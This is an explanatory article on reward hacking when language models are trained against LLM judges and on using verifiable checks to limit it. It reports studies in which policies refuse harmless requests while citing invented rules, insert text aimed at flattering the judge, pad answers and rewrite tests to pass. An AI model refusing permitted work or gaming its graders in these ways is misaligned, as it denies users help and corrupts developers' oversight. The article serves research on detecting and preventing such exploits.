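# Using verifiable checks to keep LLM judges honest in tasks without ground truth

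## Background: judges, checks and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, a stage of language model training, the model writes answers to prompts, the answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the score is the *reward*. For a maths problem or code, a short program can compute the reward. No such program exists for a story, a letter or personal advice, so developers usually use a second model, the *judge*, to score these. Judges make errors, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to learn to write answers that exploit them. Programs can still check parts of an open-ended answer, and a growing body of research tries to use these partial checks to keep a judge's errors from dominating the training.

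### How a score changes a policy

A policy does not store answers. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and each answer is one draw from them, so sixteen draws on the same prompt usually give sixteen different texts. Training shifts the probabilities. Many of the experiments on judges and checks do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers and gives answer $i$, which earned reward $r_i$, an *advantage*:

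$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they vary.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, the older standard method, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect on each prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update, and a penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy.

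Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. If all sixteen answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) attributes this limitation to prompts that are too easy or too hard and to policies whose answers have become too alike.

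Only score differences within a group affect training, so a judge that adds 0.2 to every answer's score does no harm. But if it adds 0.2 only to answers that open with a compliment, the policy will learn to open with compliments once a few answers in the group do so.

### Rewards from programs and rewards from judges

A *check* tests one property of an answer using something other than the judge's opinion, such as running the code, looking up a document or counting the words. A reward computed from a check is a *verifiable reward*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on such rewards as the usual method with a verification function in place of the learned scorer. The reward is positive if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside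 a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For coding problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company kept learned scorers out of reasoning tasks because they had proved exploitable in large training runs.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same reason for using rules wherever possible: they resist manipulation. This is truer of checking a final number than of running a test suite, which a program can sometimes pass without solving the problem. For creative writing, the report uses a learned scorer, since there is no definitive answer to compare with. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on training models to tell stories, starts from the same difficulty. Two good stories on one prompt may have hardly a sentence in common, so matching a story against a reference story is a poor measure of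 its quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a further problem with advice in medicine and science. Its quality depends on correctness, completeness, relevance and safety all at once, so it can't be judged by checking a final line. Harmlessness is also hard to check by rule, because whether a paragraph about drug doses is harmful depends on who asked and why, which no counting rule can detect.

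Judges for tasks without ground truth take several forms. The oldest in this line of work is the *reward model*. Developers collect pairs of answers, have people or another model pick the better answer in each pair, and train a network to score that answer higher. For R1, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs compared by an earlier DeepSeek model. It trained a separate harmlessness scorer on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Developers can also avoid collecting data and training a judge by prompting a general-purpose language model to rate the answer, say from 1 to 10.

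Either way a whole answer collapses into one number, and nobody can see what earned it. A *rubric* is an attempt to open that up: a written list of weighted criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and computed the reward for prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

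where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is its weight (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.3 for an optional one). They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which worked better in their tests: on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, it beat plain rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion, marked by a program.

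A criterion is a check only if something other than the judge decides whether it is met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, lists verifiability among the properties of a good rubric, meaning that different markers can apply a criterion independently and reproducibly. But two markers can agree and both be wrong. Language models still mark most rubric criteria, and *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but says that no program can confirm them.

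*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the earlier single-number reward model with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge.

### What a judge's score contains

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured, without doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it a simple form. They write the judge's score $J$ for an answer as

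$$J = q + B + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Bias attaches to features of the text, such as length, flattery or self-praise, and comes back each time the feature does. Noise follows no such pattern. Reward hacking is then the case in which average $B$ rises over training while average $q$ stands still or falls. The trouble in practice is that nobody observes $q$. A developer sees $J$ go up and cannot tell from that which term is responsible. The equation is a simplification too, since a real judge may reward flattery in a weak answer and punish it in a strong one, but it is good enough to reason with.

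How far can a policy push against such a score before quality suffers? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this with care, and later work builds on them. Human verdicts cost too much for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human and defined its score as the truth, the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels, and the researchers then optimised policies against the small models. The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

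$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $\alpha$ setting the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training pairs also helped. The KL penalty did not, at least in this set-up: it had the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

Noise alone cannot produce that curve. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Measured from their averages, a score of $s$ then implies an expected true quality of

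$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Noise alone does not explain why the measured gold score fell. If noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues believe the main cause is that the policy drifts toward answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. In the equation above, this error is bias, and it grows as the policy drifts.

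More preference data gives some protection, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the policy's KL divergence budget. The paper proves this for an idealised selection problem, and the result closely fits its experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model stands in for the human. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation stops improving true quality and risks reducing it. Doubling the useful KL budget would therefore require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. A check that takes almost no compute to run on every answer looks attractive by comparison, if it works.

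### What a check can reach: a letter to a tenant

Suppose a tenant has received notice to leave a flat and asks a language model for a letter of advice. A program can test some properties of a good letter. If the letter cites a section of housing law, the program can check whether that section is in a database of statutes. If the tenant asked for one page, it can count the words. It can also add the period the law allows for a reply to the date on the notice, and compare the result with the deadline in the letter.

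Each of these tests is narrower than it sounds. A section of law can exist but be irrelevant to the tenant's case. The deadline test is only as good as its rule, including how that rule handles deadlines that fall on a Sunday. Still, each result comes from a statute book, a count or a calendar, so confident prose can't change it.

A good letter must also be tactful toward a frightened person, show judgment about whether to contest the notice or negotiate for more time when the law would support either, and suit this tenant, who mentioned in passing that the landlord is also their employer. An experienced housing adviser could assess all of these qualities but a program can't, so they are left to the LLM judge.

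*Coverage* is the share of an answer's quality that the checks in use measure. If an adviser gave 6 of the tenant's letter's 16 points to the citation, length and deadline, which the checks measure, coverage would be 6/16, a little over a third. Nobody knows the right weights, so the number is only illustrative, but coverage varies widely between tasks, from nearly complete for a sum to almost none for a love poem. Gunjal and colleagues instead use the word for the range of qualities that a rubric mentions. A rubric for the tenant's letter could mention every quality that matters, and the checks would still measure only about a third of the letter's quality. Rubrics also have gaps, and Mahmoud and colleagues trace part of the reward hacking they observe to failures missing from the rubric's criteria.

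### Four jobs for a check

The most direct way to use a check is to include its result in the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which studies agents that search the web and write research reports, adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and tool use to a judge's rubric score.

Checks can also be used to train the judge before it scores any policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge for output in the right format and for marks and extracted values that match a stored answer key. The key comes from several stronger models marking the same answers, so the judge can still learn any errors those models share.

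Some checks block one known trick. If a judge overrates long letters, a developer can set a word limit and give zero to any letter that exceeds it, regardless of the judge's score. A rule like this, which counts the judge's score only if the answer passes a check, is a *gate*. DeepSeek countered the same trick in the data for its helpfulness scorer by keeping the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths overall, so that length would not predict which answer was preferred.

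The remaining use of a check is to detect, from outside training, whether a policy is exploiting its reward. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent at Meta wrote test problems meant to be hard for a fixed set of models. The agent could have learned those models' quirks and written problems that were hard only for them. The researchers therefore also gave the problems to other models and never showed the agent the results. If the other models had found the problems easy, that would have shown that the agent was exploiting quirks of the original set. Such a check has to stay out of the reward, because the policy would otherwise be trained to satisfy it too.

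The formula for the advantage shows why none of this resolves the problem. Suppose the reward adds the citation check to the judge's score. Early in training, some of the sixteen letters cite laws that do not exist and lose reward, so the policy learns to cite real ones. Once all sixteen do, the check adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the advantages. It still discourages invented laws, because a letter that cited one would lose reward relative to the others. But the judge alone now determines which letters the policy learns to favour, based on qualities that no check covers. On the other hand, a program can detect many of the tricks that win over a judge, especially length, and a judge trained on cases with known answers may also score other cases better. It is therefore unclear whether checking part of an answer reduces exploitation of the judge on the rest or only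 shifts the exploitation there.

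## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

Whether partial checks can help depends on what a policy does when only a judge scores it. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, studied this in four training runs that differed only in the subject of the prompts and the judge. As training went on, they had stronger models rescore the answers the judge had scored.

### Two training judges and a panel

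The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Of the four training runs, two used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of criteria written by language models. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Training used GRPO, with sixteen answers sampled per prompt.

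The researchers used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reference judges. These were three leading models of early 2026 from different developers, and they took no part in training. To choose the training judges, the researchers had candidates mark answers the policy gave before training, and picked one from each end of the range. The weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's errors were generous. In science, it gave credit that the panel withheld on 19.8% of all criteria, and withheld credit that the panel gave on only 4.4%. Generous errors matter most here because a policy can earn reward from them.

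Developers still use weak judges because they cost less. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained against GPT-4o-mini, and their reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about twenty times as much. A training run calls its judge for every sampled answer, so they could afford to use Sonnet only for periodic tests.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members' verdicts with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per subject from medical and science experts. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which is scored out of 100 here and gives passes and fails equal weight even if one is much more common. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, as did gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, three to seven points below the panel. These scores don't show how well GPT-4o-mini judges a policy trained against it, because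 the labelled answers came from GPT-4 models that had no such training.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward usually mixes real improvement with exploited errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just begun to get credit for. Every 25 training steps they had the policy answer 300 test prompts. Take all the criteria, across these prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the one before, and call this set $C_t$. Let $U_t$ be those among them that all three panel members reject. With $w_c$ for the weight of criterion $c$, the *exploitation rate* is

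$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{c \in U_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. This definition is cautious because a credit does not count toward the rate if even one panel member accepts it.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of both runs, most of the new credit went to criteria that every panel member considered unmet. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

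The rate can rise even if the number of errors stays the same, because once a policy has run out of real improvements, the few new credits it still earns will be mostly errors. The panel's scores suggest that this is at least part of what happened. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, ending at 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the last checkpoint.

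The two medical runs were also evaluated independently of the judges on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics. The policy started at 0.214. Under the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed roughly at that level. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern under the weak judge, with the exploitation rate again starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

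Yang and colleagues found the same divergence with newer policies from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. On the hard portion of HealthBench, the reference score of their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. They point out that a constant bias in the judge can't produce this. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount would give higher scores than the reference, but the two scores would still rise and fall together.

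But all these references are language models, and their errors might change as the policy changes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoided this problem by using school maths problems and hiding the answer key from the judge. Averaged over repeated runs with one of the judges, the share of a small policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

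### How judges give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed, without mentioning the subject matter. The sentences fell into three groups of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. If the rubric for the tenant's letter required both the deadline and the consequence of missing it, a judge making this error would give full credit for the date alone. In 34.6% the judge credited something the answer only implied. It might, for example, accept "you have several options" as telling the tenant that they may contest the notice. In the remaining 29.4% the judge matched the answer to the criterion too loosely,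 so a paragraph about eviction in general would earn the credit for explaining the rule against retaliatory eviction.

In the largest subgroup, 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Every judge already had instructions to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing, so a clearer instruction is unlikely to fix the problem.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric marking in general rather than from one model's quirks. That may be right, but some of the uniformity may also come from the method, since one model described all the failures and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions into a fixed set of types.

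### What the rubric leaves out

The failures described so far come from *judge error*, where the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. A policy can also exploit *rubric omission*, where the judge marks every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters, so a better judge does not fix the problem.

To look for it, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These were the same judges reading the same answers. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy gained and lost:

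| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A plausible explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but very hard to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria it met went from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to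 5,778 characters.

The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to rate concision, count specific false claims, and mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. A patient who wants every detail might prefer the trained policy's answers. The correctness scale was also based on the number of errors, with five or more earning the lowest mark, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same proportion of errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more claims and more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims barely changed. Longer answers may therefore explain some of the fall in correctness, though the extra false statements still matter to someone reading medical advice.

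HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to errors and unwanted content. On its prompts, the trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24, but it fell while the HealthBench score rose. The rise in the HealthBench score under the strong judge is therefore good evidence against judge error but much weaker evidence that the answers got better overall, because HealthBench is itself a rubric that mostly rewards content.

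A stronger judge roughly halved the fall in overall rating in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the best of the four runs, the trained policy beat the original in only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their account of the cause correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. A later experiment by another group makes the account more convincing, because it changed the suspected cause. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on RubricHub with a different judge. When the reward counted only the criteria met, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the original in 10.6% of comparisons on medical test prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. They then added a second quantity, *precision*. A language model split each answer into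 sentences and decided which of them were both factually correct and needed to meet the rubric, and precision $P$ was the share that passed. With $R$ for the rubric score, the reward became

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the rubric score counts relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that meets 90% of the rubric but has only 20% useful and correct sentences gets about 0.33, so it can't make up for padding by covering more. The preference for the trained policy rose to 68.0% and 74.1%. Answers became 2.6 times shorter than under the original reward and met about as much of the rubric.

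A language model decides which sentences are correct and necessary, so precision in this sense is not a verifiable check. Ryu and colleagues used it to fill a gap in the rubric, and it worked well within their runs. But it also gives the policy a second model judgment to exploit, and the candidate training judges they tested agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary.

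### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Computing the exploitation rate requires three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It relies on the fact that these policies can already write answers that are much better by the rubric's standard when they can see the rubric. Before training, the model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when its instructions included the criteria. The weak-judge policy, which answered without them, never scored above 0.38.

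So the researchers show the policy the rubric, let it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then ask how probable those same answers would be if the policy had seen only the prompt. For an answer $o$, let $\ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)$ be its average log-probability per token with the rubric in view and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)$ the same without it. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\,\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)\,\right]$$

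$\Delta$ is normally negative because the answers are less probable without the rubric than with it. As $\Delta$ rises toward zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If $\Delta$ stops rising or starts to fall, the policy is no longer learning to meet the rubric's criteria, regardless of how the judge's score changes.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training. The training judge's score showed no sign that training should stop. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training judge's highest score. These differences are small, though a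 longer run would probably have made the result of following the training judge worse.

The gap takes little compute to measure and can warn a developer about judge error, but it can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out. If the rubric is incomplete, a policy that follows it more and more closely will appear to be improving. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which suggested that training should continue, even though judges without a rubric already preferred the original model.

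### Judges that reason before they score

Since the strong judge did so much better than the weak one, an obvious next step is to have the judge reason before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and treated one model's judgments as ground truth. That model was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the strong training judge in the medicine and science runs.

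The model gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results on 1,000 held-out prompts.

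Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up openly reward hacking. Most got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their reference score collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and let the reference score peak higher first, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not help at any of the four strengths tested. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt did not help either, although they raised the judge's agreement with the reference from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

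When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers inspected more than one hundred answers from the policy that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It had learned to consistently decline harmless requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and add text telling the judge that its answer was good. The judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative answers, but gpt-oss-120b kept giving high scores even after several rounds of stronger warnings.

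The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The policy scored 89.6% on its creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on its harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, used similar means to score 90.8% on the creative prompts and 86.2% on the technical ones. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score this high, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

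Agreement with the reference did not predict which judges would lead to open hacking. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely (89.7) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9), yet of the two, only the 14-billion-parameter judge led to open hacking. Reasoning judges trained without the imitation stage had agreement scores of 85.1 and 86.0, and policies hacked them openly too. A possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues did not test directly, is that a judge trained to imitate the reference's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the small judge also fool the reference. A judge without that training would have different flaws, which the reference can detect.

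This result also affects how to read the half of the earlier experiment in which gpt-oss-120b held up well as a training judge and the exploitation rate stayed flat. In those runs, the judge gave a separate verdict on each of many narrow criteria, which probably made it harder to persuade than if it had given a single score for the whole answer. But the runs were also shorter, at fewer than 500 steps, whereas use of the deceptive strategy rose sharply after 700 or more. The comparison is rough because steps in the two studies are not the same size, but a flat rate over a short run is still weak evidence about a long one. Using a panel of judges from several developers offers some protection, since both of the large judges that the Llama policy fooled, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI.

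### Which exploits a program could have caught

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) calls a criterion *mechanical* if a program can compute the verdict from the text of the answer alone, such as a check on word count, capital letters, forbidden terms, valid format or arithmetic. All other criteria are *semantic*, and a person or a model has to read the answer to judge them. The paper also describes a policy trained with a judge that only reads, the most accurate of the earlier judges tested. The policy learned to state that it had followed its instructions, and its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, fell below its score before training.

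Applied to the exploits in this section, the test gives a mixed result:

| Exploit | Reported by | Could a mechanical check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers several times longer, or cut off at the length limit | Mahmoud and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Yes, by counting |
| Repeated headings and placeholder lists | Yang and colleagues | Mostly, by matching patterns |
| False claims of having followed a format rule | Liu and Wang | Yes, by testing the rule |
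| Set words or layouts that a judge overrates | Wang and colleagues, who planted these biases in a judge | Yes, once someone knows what to look for |
| A fluent solution with a wrong sum | Wang | Yes, by redoing the sum |
| Routine safety disclaimers | Mahmoud and colleagues | Their presence, but not whether the reader needs them |
| False medical or scientific claims | Mahmoud and colleagues | Only with a reliable source to compare them with |
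| Half-met, implied or loosely matched criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues | Almost never |
| Refusals with text aimed at the judge | Liu and colleagues | Only wording that someone has already seen |

Length is the problem best suited to a verifiable check, because it grew in every medical and science run and words are easy to count. A word limit might also have prevented some of the false claims, if they increased mainly because the answers contained more claims of every kind. But it would not have controlled which sentences the policy dropped, so the policy could have kept the disclaimers that earn credit and cut the explanation that a patient needs.

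Checks help least with the judge's errors in marking criteria. Of the 53,447 such errors that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, only about 3% involved an answer that gave fewer items than the criterion asked for, which a program could sometimes count. The other 97% depended on meaning: whether a sentence states something or only hints at it, or whether two medical concepts are the same. These rubrics asked mostly for facts, and a rubric full of formatting rules would give a different split. But for this kind of advice, checks would have left nearly all of the judge's errors uncorrected.

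A program can search for the phrases the policy used in its deceptive refusals, but only after someone has read the answers and noticed them, and a policy that loses reward for one phrasing may find another. The answers were bad because they did not do what the user asked, and someone has to read them to recognise that. They could easily have passed a minimum word count, because the text addressed to the judge counts towards it.

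## Ways to combine a check with a judge's score

The formula that combines a check's result and the judge's score into a reward determines how much a policy can still gain by swaying the judge. Developers mostly use four designs. They add the two scores, count the judge's score only if the answer passes the check, rescale the judge's scores separately for passing and failing answers, or assign each rubric criterion to either a program or a judge.

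We can compare these designs using four versions of the tenant's letter. Suppose the check $c$ is 1 if every law cited in the letter exists in the statute database and 0 otherwise, and the judge gives a score $J$ between 0 and 1. Two letters are honest attempts. The other two contain an exploit, such as a closing paragraph that praises the letter's thoroughness, and the judge gives both of them a score of 1. The table shows each letter's reward under several designs, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

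| Letter | Check | Judge alone | Sum, $w = 0.3$ | Gate | Rescaled, $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1 | 0.6 (−0.77) | 0.9 (−0.09) | 0.6 (+0.47) | 0.9 (+0.78) |
| Failing exploit | 0 | 1.0 (+0.99) | 1.0 (+0.26) | 0 (−0.94) | 0.1 (−0.78) |
| Passing exploit | 1 | 1.0 (+0.99) | 1.3 (+1.31) | 1.0 (+1.41) | 1.1 (+1.18) |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.5 (−1.21) | 0.5 (−1.49) | 0 (−0.94) | −0.1 (−1.18) |

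### Adding the scores

The simplest design is a weighted sum:

$$r = J + w\,c$$

With $w = 0.3$, the failing exploit earns 1.0, while the honest pass earns only 0.9 and gets a slightly negative advantage. The policy learns to favour a letter with an invented law and some self-praise over an honest letter with real laws. To reverse the order, $w$ must exceed the gap between the judge's scores for the two letters, which is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

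Nobody knows before training how large that gap will become, but if the judge's scores run from 0 to 1, any weight above 1 puts every passing answer above every failing one. However, the judge then has little influence in groups where some answers pass and others fail. As $w$ grows, the advantages of both passing letters approach +1 and those of both failing letters approach −1, so tact and good advice hardly count.

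Reward models make the weight harder to choose because their scores often have no fixed range. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) added a reward model's score to the share of written rules that an answer satisfied. They multiplied that share by 10 and subtracted 7.5 before adding it, to bring the two scores to a similar size. With GRPO, only the factor of 10 affects training, because GRPO ignores constant shifts. A language model decided whether each rule was satisfied, so these rules were not verifiable checks, but a verifiable check would raise the same problem of scale. The problem grows with the number of terms in the reward, and some rewards for long factual answers have three.

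Changing a reward's weight can also have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was much easier than answering correctly. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

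Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% under the researchers' own variant of GRPO. More answers exceeded the length limit (29.2% instead of 2.1% under GRPO), a tradeoff that a developer who cares more about correctness would accept.

### Counting the judge's score only after a pass

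A gate multiplies the two scores:

$$r = c\,J$$

The failing exploit now gets zero reward whatever score the judge gives it, and there is no weight to choose. But the passing exploit still has the largest advantage, three times that of the honest pass. The gate also gives the honest failure the same zero as the failing exploit, so the policy can't learn from this group which failing letter was the better attempt.

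A gate works best against an exploit that the check can detect directly. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. An agent could write plain text, give the file a Word extension and still get partial credit from a judge that read only the text. The developers therefore gave zero reward whenever a file was missing or malformed. The training reward rose steadily with this gate but collapsed after step 40 in a run without it.

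*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares multiplying the check's result by a learned score with adding the two. The learned score came from a discriminator, a model trained alongside the policy to tell the policy's answers from example answers. The choice of formula made little difference when the task was to fix faulty programs, but a large difference in an arithmetic task where the policy returned both its solution and the test file that checked it, so it could pass by rewriting the test. Under the sum, an answer with a rewritten test kept its reward for passing even when the discriminator classified it as the policy's. Under the product, its reward fell towards zero. Policies trained with the product cheated this way in 1% of answers, compared with over 96% for policies trained on the test alone.

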